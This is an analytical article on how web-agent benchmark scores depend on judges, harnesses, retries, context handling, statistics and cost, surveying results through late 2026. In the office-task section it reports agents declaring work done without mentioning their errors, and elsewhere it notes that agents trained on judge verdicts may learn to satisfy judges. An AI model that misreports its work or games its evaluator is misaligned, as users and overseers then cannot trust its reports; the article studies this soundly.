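For the observed 42.4%, this is (0.424 − 0.22) ÷ 0.68, which gives back the true 30%. But the result depends heavily on the error rates. Rosset and colleagues' in-house set seems to contain about 59 failed attempts, so few that the real false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 12% to 33%, rather than 22%. The corrected score would be 39% with a false positive rate of 12%, and 16% with a rate of 33%.

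The correction also fails if the error rates were measured on different agents or tasks. WebVoyager's judge passed 74.6% of Fara-7B's attempts on the WebVoyager benchmark, and the corrected score is 95% with the in-house error rates and 52% with the outside ones. The judge passed 90.6% of GPT-5's attempts, and the corrected scores are 147% and 109%, respectively. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so neither pair of error rates can be right for GPT-5 on that benchmark.

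It is safer to check a random sample of the judge's verdicts on the runs in question. Suppose a judge passes 150 of 300 attempts, and people review 50 of the passes and 50 of the failures. They find that 12 of the passes were wrong (24%) and 4 of the failures were successes (8%). The estimated number of successes is 150 × 0.76 + 150 × 0.08 = 126, so the score falls from 50% to 42%, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. This takes 100 reviews per agent, and the reviewers should not see the judge's verdict until they have given their own.

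## Fixing the agent's set-up and reporting the score

Even when every verdict is right, a score depends on the harness, the budget and the date of the test as well as the model. *Fara-7B* (2025), a Microsoft paper, reports that GPT-5 completed 57.7% of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks. On the *Online Mind2Web* page of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by researchers at Princeton University, the same model completed 42.3% in one harness and 32.0% in another.

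### Why Operator scored both 87% and 68.6%

OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025) reports that the model behind Operator, its browser agent, completed 87% of WebVoyager's tasks. Akkil and colleagues measured 68.6% for Operator on their revised version of the benchmark. Operator completed every task on Apple's site but only 35% on Booking.com. There were 35 tasks per site, so the margin of error is wide (roughly 21% to 51% for Booking.com), but chance can't explain such a large difference between the two sites.

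A third test used computer-use-preview, the version of Operator's model that OpenAI offered to developers. It completed 70.9% of a cleaned-up WebVoyager in *Fara-7B*. The three set-ups differed in several ways:

| | OpenAI's test | Emergence's test | Microsoft's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 87% | 68.6% | 70.9% |
| Tasks | 608 of the original 643 | 535, many of them rewritten | About 595 of the originals, some 50 with new dates |
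| Retries | None | Only for failures with an outside cause | Up to five, only for browser errors |
| Judge | GPT-4o | People | Language models |
| Run dates | By January 2025 | Not given | October and November 2025 |

Akkil and colleagues list OpenAI's judge and excluded tasks as unknown, but OpenAI had described both in a separate document, *CUA eval extra information* (2025). Those details can put limits on some of the explanations.

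OpenAI's removal of 35 tasks as broken can account for at most 5 of the 18 points. Operator completed about 529 of the other 608 tasks, so it would still have scored 82% if it had failed all 35.

The new tasks could explain more. Akkil and colleagues replaced about 15% of the original tasks because they were too easy. If Operator had passed all of those and failed every replacement, its score would have fallen by about 15 points. The real effect was probably much smaller. But the revised benchmark also required the agent to finish on a named site, and nobody has measured how much that requirement lowered the score.

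Expired dates are unlikely to explain the difference between the two scores. Any impossible tasks OpenAI left in its list would normally have lowered its score, but its 87% is the higher of the two.

Judging errors could explain none of the gap or more than half of it. Rosset and colleagues measured two sets of error rates for WebVoyager's GPT-4o judge. With the first set, a true score of 68.6% would appear as 66%, and with the second, as 79%.

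The Microsoft result suggests something else also mattered. Its tasks were close to the originals and language models judged them, yet the score was 16 points below OpenAI's. The developer version also completed only 42.9% of Online-Mind2Web, while Xue and colleagues had found 61.3% for Operator. Similar drops on both benchmarks suggest a shared cause, such as the different harness, a different model version or changes to the websites. The published results aren't enough to distinguish between these three.

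Three further comparisons could show how much the judge, the task list and changes to the sites each affect the score. Testers could score the same saved runs with both judges, run one version of the agent on both task lists in the same week, and repeat one of those runs months later with nothing changed except the sites. Until then, 68.6% is the safer guide to how often Operator finished such tasks on the required site, because people checked the runs.

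### What to state with a score

OpenAI warned that WebVoyager results may not be comparable, since testers ran them at different times and removed different tasks. A complete report lets readers see such differences. The entries below are for an invented test:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and effort | Exact model version, high reasoning effort |
| Harness and tools | Harness version 2.1, browser only, no command line |
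| Prompt | Published in full, no hints about individual sites |
| Start page and search | Each site's home page, search engines blocked |
| Limits | 100 steps, 2 million tokens and 30 minutes per task |
| Context handling | Last five observations and all earlier reasoning kept |
| Location and access | One server in the United States, no proxies |
| Run dates | 2–5 November 2026 |
| Tasks | Version 1.3, 300 tasks, 8 excluded for listed reasons |
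| Attempts and retries | One attempt, one rerun if the site is down |
| Judge | Model version and prompt, 100 verdicts checked by people |
| Cost and time | Average per task, with the prices used |
| Records | A result and screenshots for every task |

For deep-search questions, the entry on search should also name the search engine and the blocked pages.

Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp with extended thinking turned off because the model did better that way. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million per question improved the scores of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 but not that of the older Sonnet 4.5, so the gap between two models can depend on the limit the tester chooses.

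Prompts and scoring differ even on WebArena, where the sites stay the same. OpenAI gave its agent a separate prompt for each site, with tips on menus and answer formats. One tip was to draft emails without sending them, which avoids a known cause of failure on some shopping tasks. Anthropic used general prompts, but it replaced the GPT-4 model in WebArena's official scorer with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and rewrote the scorer's prompt. Anthropic's table lists Opus 4.6 at 68.0% and OpenAI's agent at 58.1%, but the two tests differed in prompts and scoring as well as in the model.

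A report should state separately how the agent accessed the sites. To avoid blocks on WebVoyager, Andreux and colleagues sent their traffic through rotating proxies and moved all Google-dependent tasks to Bing. An agent tested from a single office connection would have faced different obstacles. The team judged success by a majority vote of three GPT-4o verdicts, each based on the last five screenshots.

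Akkil and colleagues also recommend publishing a video or screenshots of every run and reporting how long tasks take. Operator's task times ranged from 29 seconds to almost 23 minutes.

### Retries, self-checks and teams

A tester can raise a model's score without changing the model by giving it more chances. Users would also see some of these gains, but others depend on knowing the right answer.

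Pass@k is the share of tasks solved in at least one of k attempts, so a higher k usually gives a higher score. On WebArena, Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 scored 68.0% at pass@1 and 74.0% at pass@5, while Opus 4.5 scored 65.3% and 73.0%. Comparing Opus 4.5's pass@5 with Opus 4.6's pass@1 would wrongly put the older model ahead. A user has no official scorer to pick out the successful attempt, so pass@1 is closer to what the user gets.

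The increase is also much smaller than it would be if failures were random. If every task had the same 68% chance of success on each attempt, the agent would solve 1 − 0.32⁵ = 99.7% of tasks at least once in five attempts. Instead, it failed 26% of the tasks all five times and succeeded in an average of 68 ÷ 74 = 92% of attempts on the rest. Most failures were therefore not due to chance, although faulty scoring rules may explain some of the tasks that never passed.

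A retry rule that doesn't use the reference answer can help a real user. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) let a small search agent restart up to four times, but only if it had run out of turns without answering. This raised its BrowseComp score from 54.5% to 61.6%. They describe the agent as outperforming Gemini 3 Pro, which has a published score of 59.2%, but without restarts the agent scored below that.

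Self-checking goes further by allowing retries after a complete answer. In *Bathys*, Chen and colleagues had their agent review its own trajectory for logical consistency and supporting evidence. If the review failed, the agent tried again, and the first trajectory to pass supplied the answer. The 27-billion-parameter version scored as follows:

| Question set | Without self-checking | With self-checking |
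|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-ZH (289 questions) | 71.97% | 78.20% |
| Xbench-DeepSearch (100 questions) | 70.00% | 75.00% |
| Seal-0 (111 questions) | 62.16% | 65.77% |

On BrowseComp-ZH, the gain is 18 more correct answers. The agent also used self-checking to get its headline BrowseComp score of 80.49%. Its score without self-checking, 75.5%, comes from a sample of 200 questions, so the difference between the two scores isn't a reliable measure of the benefit.

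Agents can also work in parallel. Anthropic had a lead agent delegate all its searching to other agents. After corrections for leaked answers, this team scored 2.8 points higher on BrowseComp than the best single agent. The set-ups had different token limits, so the gain may come from extra computation rather than the division of labour.

Extra attempts can help on navigation tasks too. In Akkil and colleagues' list of published WebVoyager results, Google's Project Mariner scored 83.5% normally and 90.5% with tree search, which explores several possible routes. Such results are legitimate if the report states the method and its cost, but they should be labeled when they appear beside single-attempt results.

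### When trimming old observations helps

Long searches fill the model's context, the text it can read at once, with pages it no longer needs. Many harnesses therefore delete or shorten old material. The agent in *Fara-7B*, for example, keeps all its earlier thoughts and actions but only its three latest screenshots.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, tested how much this matters. Their harness kept the five most recent observations and replaced older ones with a short placeholder. The agent's reasoning, its tool calls and any error messages stayed in place, and the agent could reopen a page if it needed it again. They tested models with between 4 billion and 284 billion parameters. Some of the results were:

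| Model | Test | Everything kept | Old observations trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | BrowseComp-Plus | 62.9% | 74.6% |
| OpenResearcher-30B-A3B | BrowseComp-Plus | 68.6% | 71.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | BrowseComp-Plus | 79.4% | 79.5% |
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | BrowseComp-Plus | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | xBench-DeepSearch | 70.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GAIA | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Qwen scores almost 6 points below OpenResearcher when the harness keeps everything, but trimming puts Qwen ahead. Even when a tester applies the same setting to every model, the choice of setting may determine how they rank.

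The BrowseComp-Plus results in the table all use the same strong retriever. With a weak one, trimming raised the scores of three of the four models tested by 6 to 7 points and the fourth by 2.7. Zhang and colleagues conclude that trimming helps most when the search engine finds good evidence but the model has trouble ignoring the rest. A stronger model can already ignore it, so trimming mainly risks removing something useful. Trimming corrected about three answers for every one it spoiled for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, but roughly one for every one it spoiled for GPT-OSS-120B.

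Measurements of attention, the weight a model gives to each part of its context, support this account. When the models began a new reasoning step, 53.7% of their attention went to their own earlier reasoning and 25.6% to tool results, mostly recent ones. They also rarely reopened pages from the middle of a search.

The evidence that trimming hurts is weaker than the evidence that it helps. GPT-OSS-120B's drop in score on GAIA was the largest in the study, but the two percentages match 75 and 70 correct answers out of 103, the size of GAIA's text-only set. A difference of five questions could easily be due to chance.

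Agents also searched more with trimming. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B made about 54 more tool calls per question, and GPT-OSS-120B made about 69 more. The study allowed 500 turns, so an agent with a much lower limit might not gain as much. A report therefore needs to state both how context was handled and what the step limit was.

### How much of a gap is chance

A benchmark contains only a sample of the tasks an agent might face. If an agent completes a share p of n tasks, the 95% margin of error is approximately

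1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

Xue and colleagues found that Operator completed 61.3% of 300 tasks. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.613 × 0.387 ÷ 300), or about 5.5 percentage points, so the confidence interval runs from 55.8% to 66.8%.

Claude 3.7 completed 56.3% of the same tasks, 5 points less than Operator. Both scores are uncertain, so if we treat the two sets of results as independent, the margin of error on the difference is 7.9 points. Operator's true lead could then be anything from −3 to 13 points, so we can't tell from this test which agent is better. It would take about 740 tasks to bring the margin down to 5 points. By the same calculation, the 10-point gap between Princeton's two GPT-5 results is larger than its margin of 7.7 points, so the harness probably made a difference.

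These margins cover only the choice of tasks and chance variation between attempts. They don't include errors caused by a biased judge or a site that blocks one agent. Even an unbiased judge adds some noise. When Xue and colleagues ran their GPT-4o judge three times on the same trajectories, the standard deviation of each agent's success rate across the runs averaged 1.1 points.

**Comparing the same tasks in pairs.** Both agents attempted the same 300 tasks, and many of those tasks were probably easy for both or hard for both. Such tasks don't help to separate the agents. What matters is b, the number of tasks that only Operator completed, and c, the number that only Claude completed. The margin on the difference is

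1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n.

Operator completed 184 tasks and Claude 169, so b − c is 15. But these totals fit many values of b and c, such as:

| Only Operator succeeds | Only Claude succeeds | Lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 tasks | 30 tasks | 5 points | −0.6 to 10.6 |
| 25 tasks | 10 tasks | 5 points | 1.2 to 8.8 |

The lead is conclusive in the second case but not quite in the first. It is conclusive only if the agents differ on fewer than about 59 tasks. If their successes were unrelated, they would differ on about 146. Readers can make this comparison only if testers publish each agent's result on every task.

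**Repeating runs or adding tasks.** OpenAI ran several tasks ten times each. Its agent created a shopping list in the to-do app Todoist in all ten attempts, but found a suitable townhouse on the property site Redfin in only three. With a single run, each task would have counted as either a success or a failure. Repeated runs measure how reliable the agent is on those tasks, but not how it would do on others.

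With n tasks and k runs of each, the variance of the score is

(B + W ÷ k) ÷ n,

where B is the variance in success rates between tasks and W is the average variance between attempts at the same task. More runs reduce only the part that depends on W, while more tasks reduce both.

Opus 4.6's WebArena results suggest that adding tasks can reduce the margin of error much more than repeating runs. If the model has a 92% chance of solving each task it ever solved and no chance on the rest, the margin of error on WebArena's 812 tasks is 3.2 points with one run and 2.9 with five. One run on five times as many tasks would reduce it to 1.4. The real margins are probably wider, since the 812 tasks share 241 templates.

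Repeated runs are still worth paying for when the test is meant to measure reliability. Someone who orders the same groceries every week wants to know whether the agent succeeds nine times in ten or every time. On live sites, spreading the runs over several days helps, because the pages may barely change in one afternoon.

Running a task repeatedly can also show whether its wording affects the agent's success. OpenAI's agent found a suitable London concert hall in eight of ten attempts when the prompt gave exact hours and suggested checking the filters, and in three of ten without those details. If the wording made no difference, a gap that large would still occur about 7% of the time, so the result is only suggestive.

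### Counting the cost

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists the total cost of model calls beside each agent's accuracy. Dividing that cost by the number of completed tasks shows how differently agents with similar scores can perform:

| Model | Tasks completed | Listed cost | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, in the SeeAct harness | 42.3% | $171 | $1.35 |
| GPT-5, in another harness | 32.0% | $736 | $7.67 |
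| Claude Sonnet 4, best result | 40.0% | $1,577 | $13.14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, best result | 29.0% | $9 | $0.10 |

Some of the listed costs are too high, however. According to a notice dated 5 October 2026 on its *Online Mind2Web* page, the leaderboard's software counted some model responses twice. This exactly doubled the costs and token counts for the affected models, and the team hasn't yet recalculated them. Figures for the other models are correct.

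Even with this error, GPT-5 is cheaper than Claude Sonnet 4 in SeeAct. Claude Sonnet 4's listed cost is 9.2 times GPT-5's, so the true ratio must be 4.6, 9.2 or 18.4. But when two listed costs differ by less than a factor of two, the error could reverse their order. For example, GPT-4.1 is listed at $237 and another, cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 run at $246, with almost the same accuracy, so either could be the cheaper of the two.

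The costs also leave out discounts for cached text, which a provider has already processed. Agents often resend much of the same history at every step, so these discounts could be large. A report should give token counts, split into cached and new, as well as dollars, so that readers can apply current prices.

All 22 results on the page come from single runs. The team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability, so the page is now more useful as an example of cost reporting than as a guide to current agents.

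### What human scores mean

A human baseline also depends on its set-up. OpenAI listed human scores for WebArena and for OSWorld, a test of operating a whole computer, but none for WebVoyager, so Operator's 87% on WebVoyager doesn't show how it compares with a person. The human score for WebArena dates from 2023, before Anthropic changed the scorer for its own tests.

Time limits matter most for deep search. BrowseComp-ZH dropped every draft question that annotators answered within ten minutes, so those annotators would have scored 0% on the remaining questions under a ten-minute limit, even if they could have answered many of them in an afternoon. People completed 96% of REAL's short navigation tasks within three minutes, so a longer limit could hardly have raised their score.

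Motivation can also affect human scores. People paid a fixed amount per question earn more per hour if they give up on the hard ones, whereas paying them for each correct answer gives them a reason to continue. The size of this effect on web benchmarks is uncertain, but a low human score may partly reflect how soon people stopped trying.

On WideSearch, people who checked one another's work did far better than people working alone, so a team of agents that retries and checks its answers is better compared with such a group than with one person.

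A report of a human baseline should state how many people took part, what experience they had, how long they could work, how they were paid and whether they could help one another. Participants should get the same instructions and scoring as the agents and, on live sites, should work in the same week as the agents.

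## What the scores of late 2026 show

Few published scores come with full details, but web scores have risen too much since early 2025 for differences in set-up to explain the increase. It is still uncertain how much of that progress carries over to long jobs on unfamiliar sites.

### BrowseComp since April 2025

When BrowseComp came out in April 2025, OpenAI's Deep Research agent answered 51.5% of its questions correctly, a score that Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp* still lists. In September 2026, OpenAI reported a score of 91.5% for its new model in *GPT-6 Astra*.

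Steel.dev, a company that sells browser software for agents, tracks the scores that developers publish. These are some of the steps along the way:

| Reported | System | Score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Deep Research | 51.5% | OpenAI's research agent |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% | OpenAI's own test |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | Search, browsing and Python |
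| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | One agent, up to 10 million tokens |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 92.2% | Four agents in parallel |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (open weights) | 91.2% | Context shortened at 300,000 tokens |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | One agent, up to 10 million tokens |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | One agent, best score at any effort setting |
| September 2026 | AREX-2 (open weights, 27 billion parameters) | 84.0% | Up to 1,500 turns |

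Teams of agents still score somewhat higher than single agents. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% alone and 93.3% as a team, and Claude Opus 4.8 at 84.3% and 88.5%. The 93.3% is higher than any score in the table, but Steel.dev puts GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra first because it ranks that system by its team score and Mythos 5 by its single-agent score.

BrowseComp no longer separates the leading models. In OpenAI's own comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5%, Opus 5 scored 90.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.4%. The benchmark has 1,266 questions, so the margin of error on the difference between two such scores is about 2.2 points if the results are independent. Only Claude Fable 5, at 87.4%, is clearly behind the other three.

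Changing the set-up can move a score by more than the gaps between these models. Kimi K3 scored 91.2% when its harness shortened old material and 90.4% when it kept everything. An older open model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 78.6% with one method of clearing its context and 69.0% with another. OpenAI reports 82.7% for GPT-5.4, but *LiveBrowseComp* reports 72.1% using its own harness.

The top scores also have little room left to rise, because some of the reference answers are wrong. Some of the progress may come from memory rather than better searching.

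All the models in the table now have successors. OpenAI has announced GPT-6.2 in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and Google has moved on to Gemini 4. The new models' BrowseComp scores can't be much higher, because few points are left to gain.

### Online-Mind2Web and MolmoWeb 2

The trend on Online-Mind2Web's 300 live tasks is harder to interpret because the scoring methods and harnesses have changed along with the agents. The starting points are Operator's 61.3% in spring 2025, judged by people, and GPT-5's 57.7% in Microsoft's test later that year, judged by a language model.

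Open models started far behind. The Decoder reports 35.3% for MolmoWeb-8B, a small web agent from the research institute Ai2. Ai2's model page, *MolmoWeb 8B*, also lists 60.5%, but that is a pass@4 score, so it isn't comparable with Operator's 61.3%.

Ai2 released MolmoWeb 2 on 2 December 2026. According to Ai2's *Introducing MolmoWeb 2*, the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, completes 75.3% of the tasks. Developers can download its weights, training data and code.

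Ai2 first trained Qwen3.5, a general model that reads text and images, on recorded trajectories. It then trained the agent further on live websites, using a language model to judge whether each attempt had succeeded. This second stage raised the score on Online-Mind2Web from 64.8% to 75.3%.

An agent trained on a judge's verdicts may learn to satisfy judges as well as to complete tasks, so a human review of some of its runs would make the result more convincing. But the same training also raised MolmoWeb 2's score on Odysseys, a set of longer tasks, from 37.8% to 46.0%, which suggests that the agent learned something more general than how to pass one benchmark.

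The 75.3% comes from a fairly small open model, and the leading closed models may well score higher. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (8 December 2026), by the independent AI-testing firm Artificial Analysis, concludes that those models have nearly saturated public browser benchmarks. The firm had set out to build a new browser benchmark and found that the best models saturated that too.

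### Office work done from screenshots

Each of Artificial Analysis's 52 tasks gives the agent a short brief and some files in a real OneDrive folder. The agent must edit the files in the web versions of Excel, Word or PowerPoint. It can read the documents' text only from screenshots, because these programs draw much of their interface as an image. Most tasks allow 120 turns, with a limit of two hours. A program then checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit, so the score doesn't depend on a judge model.

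GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%, all at their highest effort setting. Most of the points they lost were on two tasks that involve following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100% and the other three models scored at least 99.5%. The two line tasks make up 3.8% of the total score, so Opus must have earned roughly half the credit on them.

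Artificial Analysis also examined why seven of the models lost points. Five of them, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Reading errors caused between 48% and 100% of each model's losses.

The agents rarely told the user about their mistakes. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent reported that the work was done and mentioned no limitations. Many of these reports were probably honest errors, because an agent that misreads a number has no obvious reason to doubt the cell it fills in. But a user who relied on them would have missed the mistakes.

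Artificial Analysis says that retries don't help much because failures are fairly consistent. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong in every attempt, and the rest were on items that it got right at least once. Retries could recover some of the points lost on the second group if the user could identify the better attempt, but the agents' own reports don't reliably show which one that is.

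The top models have similar accuracy but different costs. Terra and Opus both scored 98%. An attempt cost $0.17 with Terra and $2.90 with Opus, about 17 times as much. Estimated time per task also varies, from about 1.5 minutes for Astra to 7.8 for Opus and an hour for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, one of the slower models. These estimates divide the length of each model's output by its usual speed.

The firm tried to make the tasks harder, for example by revising them until a model failed and by removing shortcuts. None of its methods produced fair tasks that separated the top models on browser use.

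### Longer tasks across several sites

In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) tried to make browser tasks harder in a different way, by making them longer. They paid 248 people in the US and UK to label tasks in their own browsing histories, and kept the 696 best examples. GPT-5.4 combined related examples into 90 longer tasks. The researchers wrote another 30, and GPT-5.4 drafted 80 more hard ones, which people reviewed. One hard task is to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, including a real game at each, transport, places to stay and local food.

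The agents work on live websites in a full desktop environment, for up to 100 steps. Each task has a list of requirements, about six on average, and a judge model checks them one at a time. These are the shares of tasks on which the agent met every requirement:

| Model | Easy (45 tasks) | Medium (46) | Hard (109) | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
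| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% | 1.8% | 31.0% |

Opus completed 44 of the 45 easy tasks but only 12 of the 109 hard ones. Part of the drop occurs because an agent must get every item on a task's list right to complete it, and the hard tasks have longer lists. Opus still averaged 53.2% of the credit on the hard tasks.

The step limit also lowered the scores. Opus reached the limit on 39% of tasks and completed many more tasks when Jang and colleagues allowed 200 steps. Longer runs would be slower and more expensive for users, since 100 steps already took about 30 minutes and cost about $2.50.

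Many of the runs that scored zero failed for reasons that had little to do with operating the browser. Opus had 12 such runs, and in 6 of them it kept gathering information and never produced the document the user wanted. GPT-5.4 had 7, and in 4 of them it wrote a sensible, detailed plan and then stopped after a few steps. On very broad tasks such as the stadium trip, both models got stuck in the first phase, for example collecting match schedules.

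Jang and colleagues compared two judges with human verdicts on 120 of Opus's runs. Their own judge agreed with the human verdicts at a kappa of 0.85, and the Online-Mind2Web judge at 0.51. But the people had marked the same list of requirements that Jang and colleagues' judge uses, which favours that judge. The choice of judge also affects the ranking, since the Online-Mind2Web judge put Sonnet 4.6 ahead of GPT-5.4.

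MolmoWeb 2 scored 46.0%, slightly above Opus 4.6's 44.5%. The difference is about three tasks, and the margin of error is roughly 10 points, so the two are effectively level. Ai2 took Opus's score from the original study, so the test set-ups may differ.

Agents also fail some tasks in other long tests. Browser Use, which makes software for web agents, ran Claude Fable 5 on 100 of its own browser tasks, and the model passed 80. Four of the 20 failures were timeouts after 30 minutes.

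OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks in web and desktop programs, and a skilled person needs a median of about 1.6 hours for each, according to the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on the tasks that work offline, up from 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These percentages are the average share of checkpoints passed, which can be far higher than the share of tasks completed. On Odysseys, Opus 4.6 earned 68.9% of the credit but completed 44.5% of the tasks. OpenAI also estimates that Astra needs about 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with 75 for Sol.

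Snorkel AI's *Computer Use* reports that even the best agents finish almost none of the longest workflows in its evaluation, however many steps they are allowed. This is compatible with the benefit of extra steps on Odysseys, because extra steps help an agent that is still making progress when it reaches the limit, but not one that has lost track of earlier work, a problem Snorkel AI also found to be common.

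### Is operating a browser a solved problem?

Around the beginning of September 2026, OpenAI was presenting GPT-6 Astra as the world's best computer-use model. But Hale (2026), in *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks*, reported on research with a much less favourable result. Such disagreements arise partly because people treat operating a page and finishing a long job across many pages as the same ability. An agent can be very good at the first and still fail at the second.

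There is strong evidence that models can operate a page. Five models lost no points to clicking, typing or saving in the office tasks, although they had to place every click from a screenshot. On the live sites in Odysseys, Opus 4.6 completed nearly all the easy tasks, and when it failed a hard one, it was typically because it kept researching for too long.

It is less clear that this skill extends to websites in general. The office tasks use only three programs, all from one company, and models have probably learned a lot about those programs in training. The tasks also don't involve checkouts or bot defences. Agents met both in ClawBench, where even the best agent failed two-thirds of its runs, partly because sites blocked it.

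The high and low scores also come from different generations of models. Artificial Analysis tested models that were current in December 2026, while the best agents on Odysseys and ClawBench were Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Four Opus models have come out since Opus 4.6, and its single-agent BrowseComp score of 83.7% is 7 points below that of Opus 5. An open model with 27 billion parameters has caught up with Opus 4.6 on Odysseys, so the strongest closed models have probably passed it. That would narrow the gap between short and long tasks, but we can only guess by how much until someone runs the newest models on the hard tasks.

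Browser operation therefore seems largely solved for leading models in familiar software, but not on the web as a whole. OSWorld 2.0 is the best evidence here that long tasks are still difficult for recent models, since GPT-6 Astra missed more than a quarter of the available credit. But it covers desktop programs as well as websites, so it can't show how much of the difficulty lies in the browser.

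Testers could set the same office tasks in an unfamiliar program with different menus to see how much the models rely on knowing Excel and Word. They could also join several of the short tasks into one long job in Excel and Word. If scores fell sharply only in the second experiment, the problem would be task length rather than unfamiliar software.

The hard tasks in Odysseys may not represent everyday browsing. GPT-5.4 drafted 80 of the 109 from human-written examples, not from anyone's browsing history. Few people plan a trip to 30 stadiums in one sitting, for example. An agent could score poorly on these tasks and still handle most of what its user does online. The scores matter more to a user who wants to delegate a whole afternoon's work.

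### What a web score predicts about other work

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra list four models' scores on BrowseComp, AutomationBench and Terminal-Bench, which allows a small comparison across different kinds of work. OpenAI groups AutomationBench with its professional tests, and Terminal-Bench measures command-line work.

| Model | BrowseComp | AutomationBench | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
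| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 41.4% | 57.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | 26.9% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 18.1% | 37.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% | 17.4% | 44.5% |

BrowseComp ranks the four models in the same order as AutomationBench, a match that would occur by chance one time in 24. The gaps between models on BrowseComp, however, don't predict the gaps on AutomationBench. Astra leads Sol by 1.1 points on BrowseComp but scores more than twice as high as Sol on AutomationBench. On Terminal-Bench, Sol drops to last place.

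The order is different again on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where Astra scored 57.2%, well below Fable 5 (63.8%) and Opus 5 (63.6%). Astra's lead on BrowseComp would have misled someone choosing a model for difficult academic questions. Four models are too few to measure a correlation, and OpenAI chose which tests to publish, but these results show that models with nearly equal BrowseComp scores can differ widely on other tests.

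Specialised training weakens the connection further. AREX-2, a 27-billion-parameter model trained for research, scored 84.0% on BrowseComp, about the same as Opus 4.6. MolmoWeb 2, a model of the same size trained to operate websites, matched Opus 4.6 on Odysseys. Neither result implies that these models can match Opus 4.6 at programming or writing.

A web score is probably most useful for predicting how well an agent will do on work with the same bottleneck. BrowseComp can help someone choose an agent for finding obscure facts, at least among models that score well below 90%. The office tasks can help someone choose one for editing files through a web page. Neither is much help in judging whether an agent can decide what a report should contain, or notice that two of its sources disagree.

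Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* tests that kind of work more closely. Its 91 tasks belong to four projects, each spanning several weeks, with thousands of input files in total, and the agent must produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. The firm used the banking project to build 25 longer browser tasks, which have a median of 10 source files and take between 350 and 900 turns each. An agent could fail one of these by misunderstanding the bank's data, even if it operated Excel perfectly.

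### When the agent can use code instead

Artificial Analysis also ran the office tasks without a browser. The agent got the same files and instructions, plus tools for running code and viewing images. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher this way, close to 100%, at a half to a third of the cost. The cost of an attempt fell from $0.17 to about $0.09 with Terra, and from $2.90 to $0.94 with Opus. On the longer banking tasks, the saving was about 80% for Terra and 90% for GPT-6 Luna.

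Code can read a cell's value directly from the file, so the agent doesn't have to recognise it in a picture. This probably explains much of the gain, since misread screens caused most of the losses in the browser. Using code also takes fewer steps, because one program can change a thousand cells that the agent would otherwise have to find and edit through the interface.

Code did better even though the comparison was slightly unfair to it. Some instructions named actions in the Office interface, such as cutting with Ctrl+X, and Artificial Analysis left those instructions unchanged.

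Browser skill is therefore a poor guide to how well agents will do office work at a company where they can open files directly. An agent that is bad at clicking may be excellent at using a spreadsheet library. Agents still need a browser for sites they can't access any other way, such as a small shop's checkout or a local council's application form. These sites vary more than Excel does, so a score of 98% on the office tasks may overstate how well an agent would do on them.

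Agents sometimes use code even in tests of browsing. When a product page failed to load properly in Odysseys, GPT-5.4 searched the page's source code for the stock level and sizes, a method it used in 23 runs. In eight runs, it filled a spreadsheet by encoding a whole table in a short program and pasting the result all at once. These methods are sensible, and a user would probably welcome them, but they mean that a score on such a test measures some programming skill as well as browsing.

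To measure browser skill alone, a tester has to close these routes. Artificial Analysis did so by allowing only browser actions on pages whose contents the agent could not read from the source. A tester who wants to know whether an agent can do the job should leave the routes open and also run the same tasks with code tools. If the agent does better with code, the browser is limiting it. If it fails both ways, it is more likely having trouble understanding the task.
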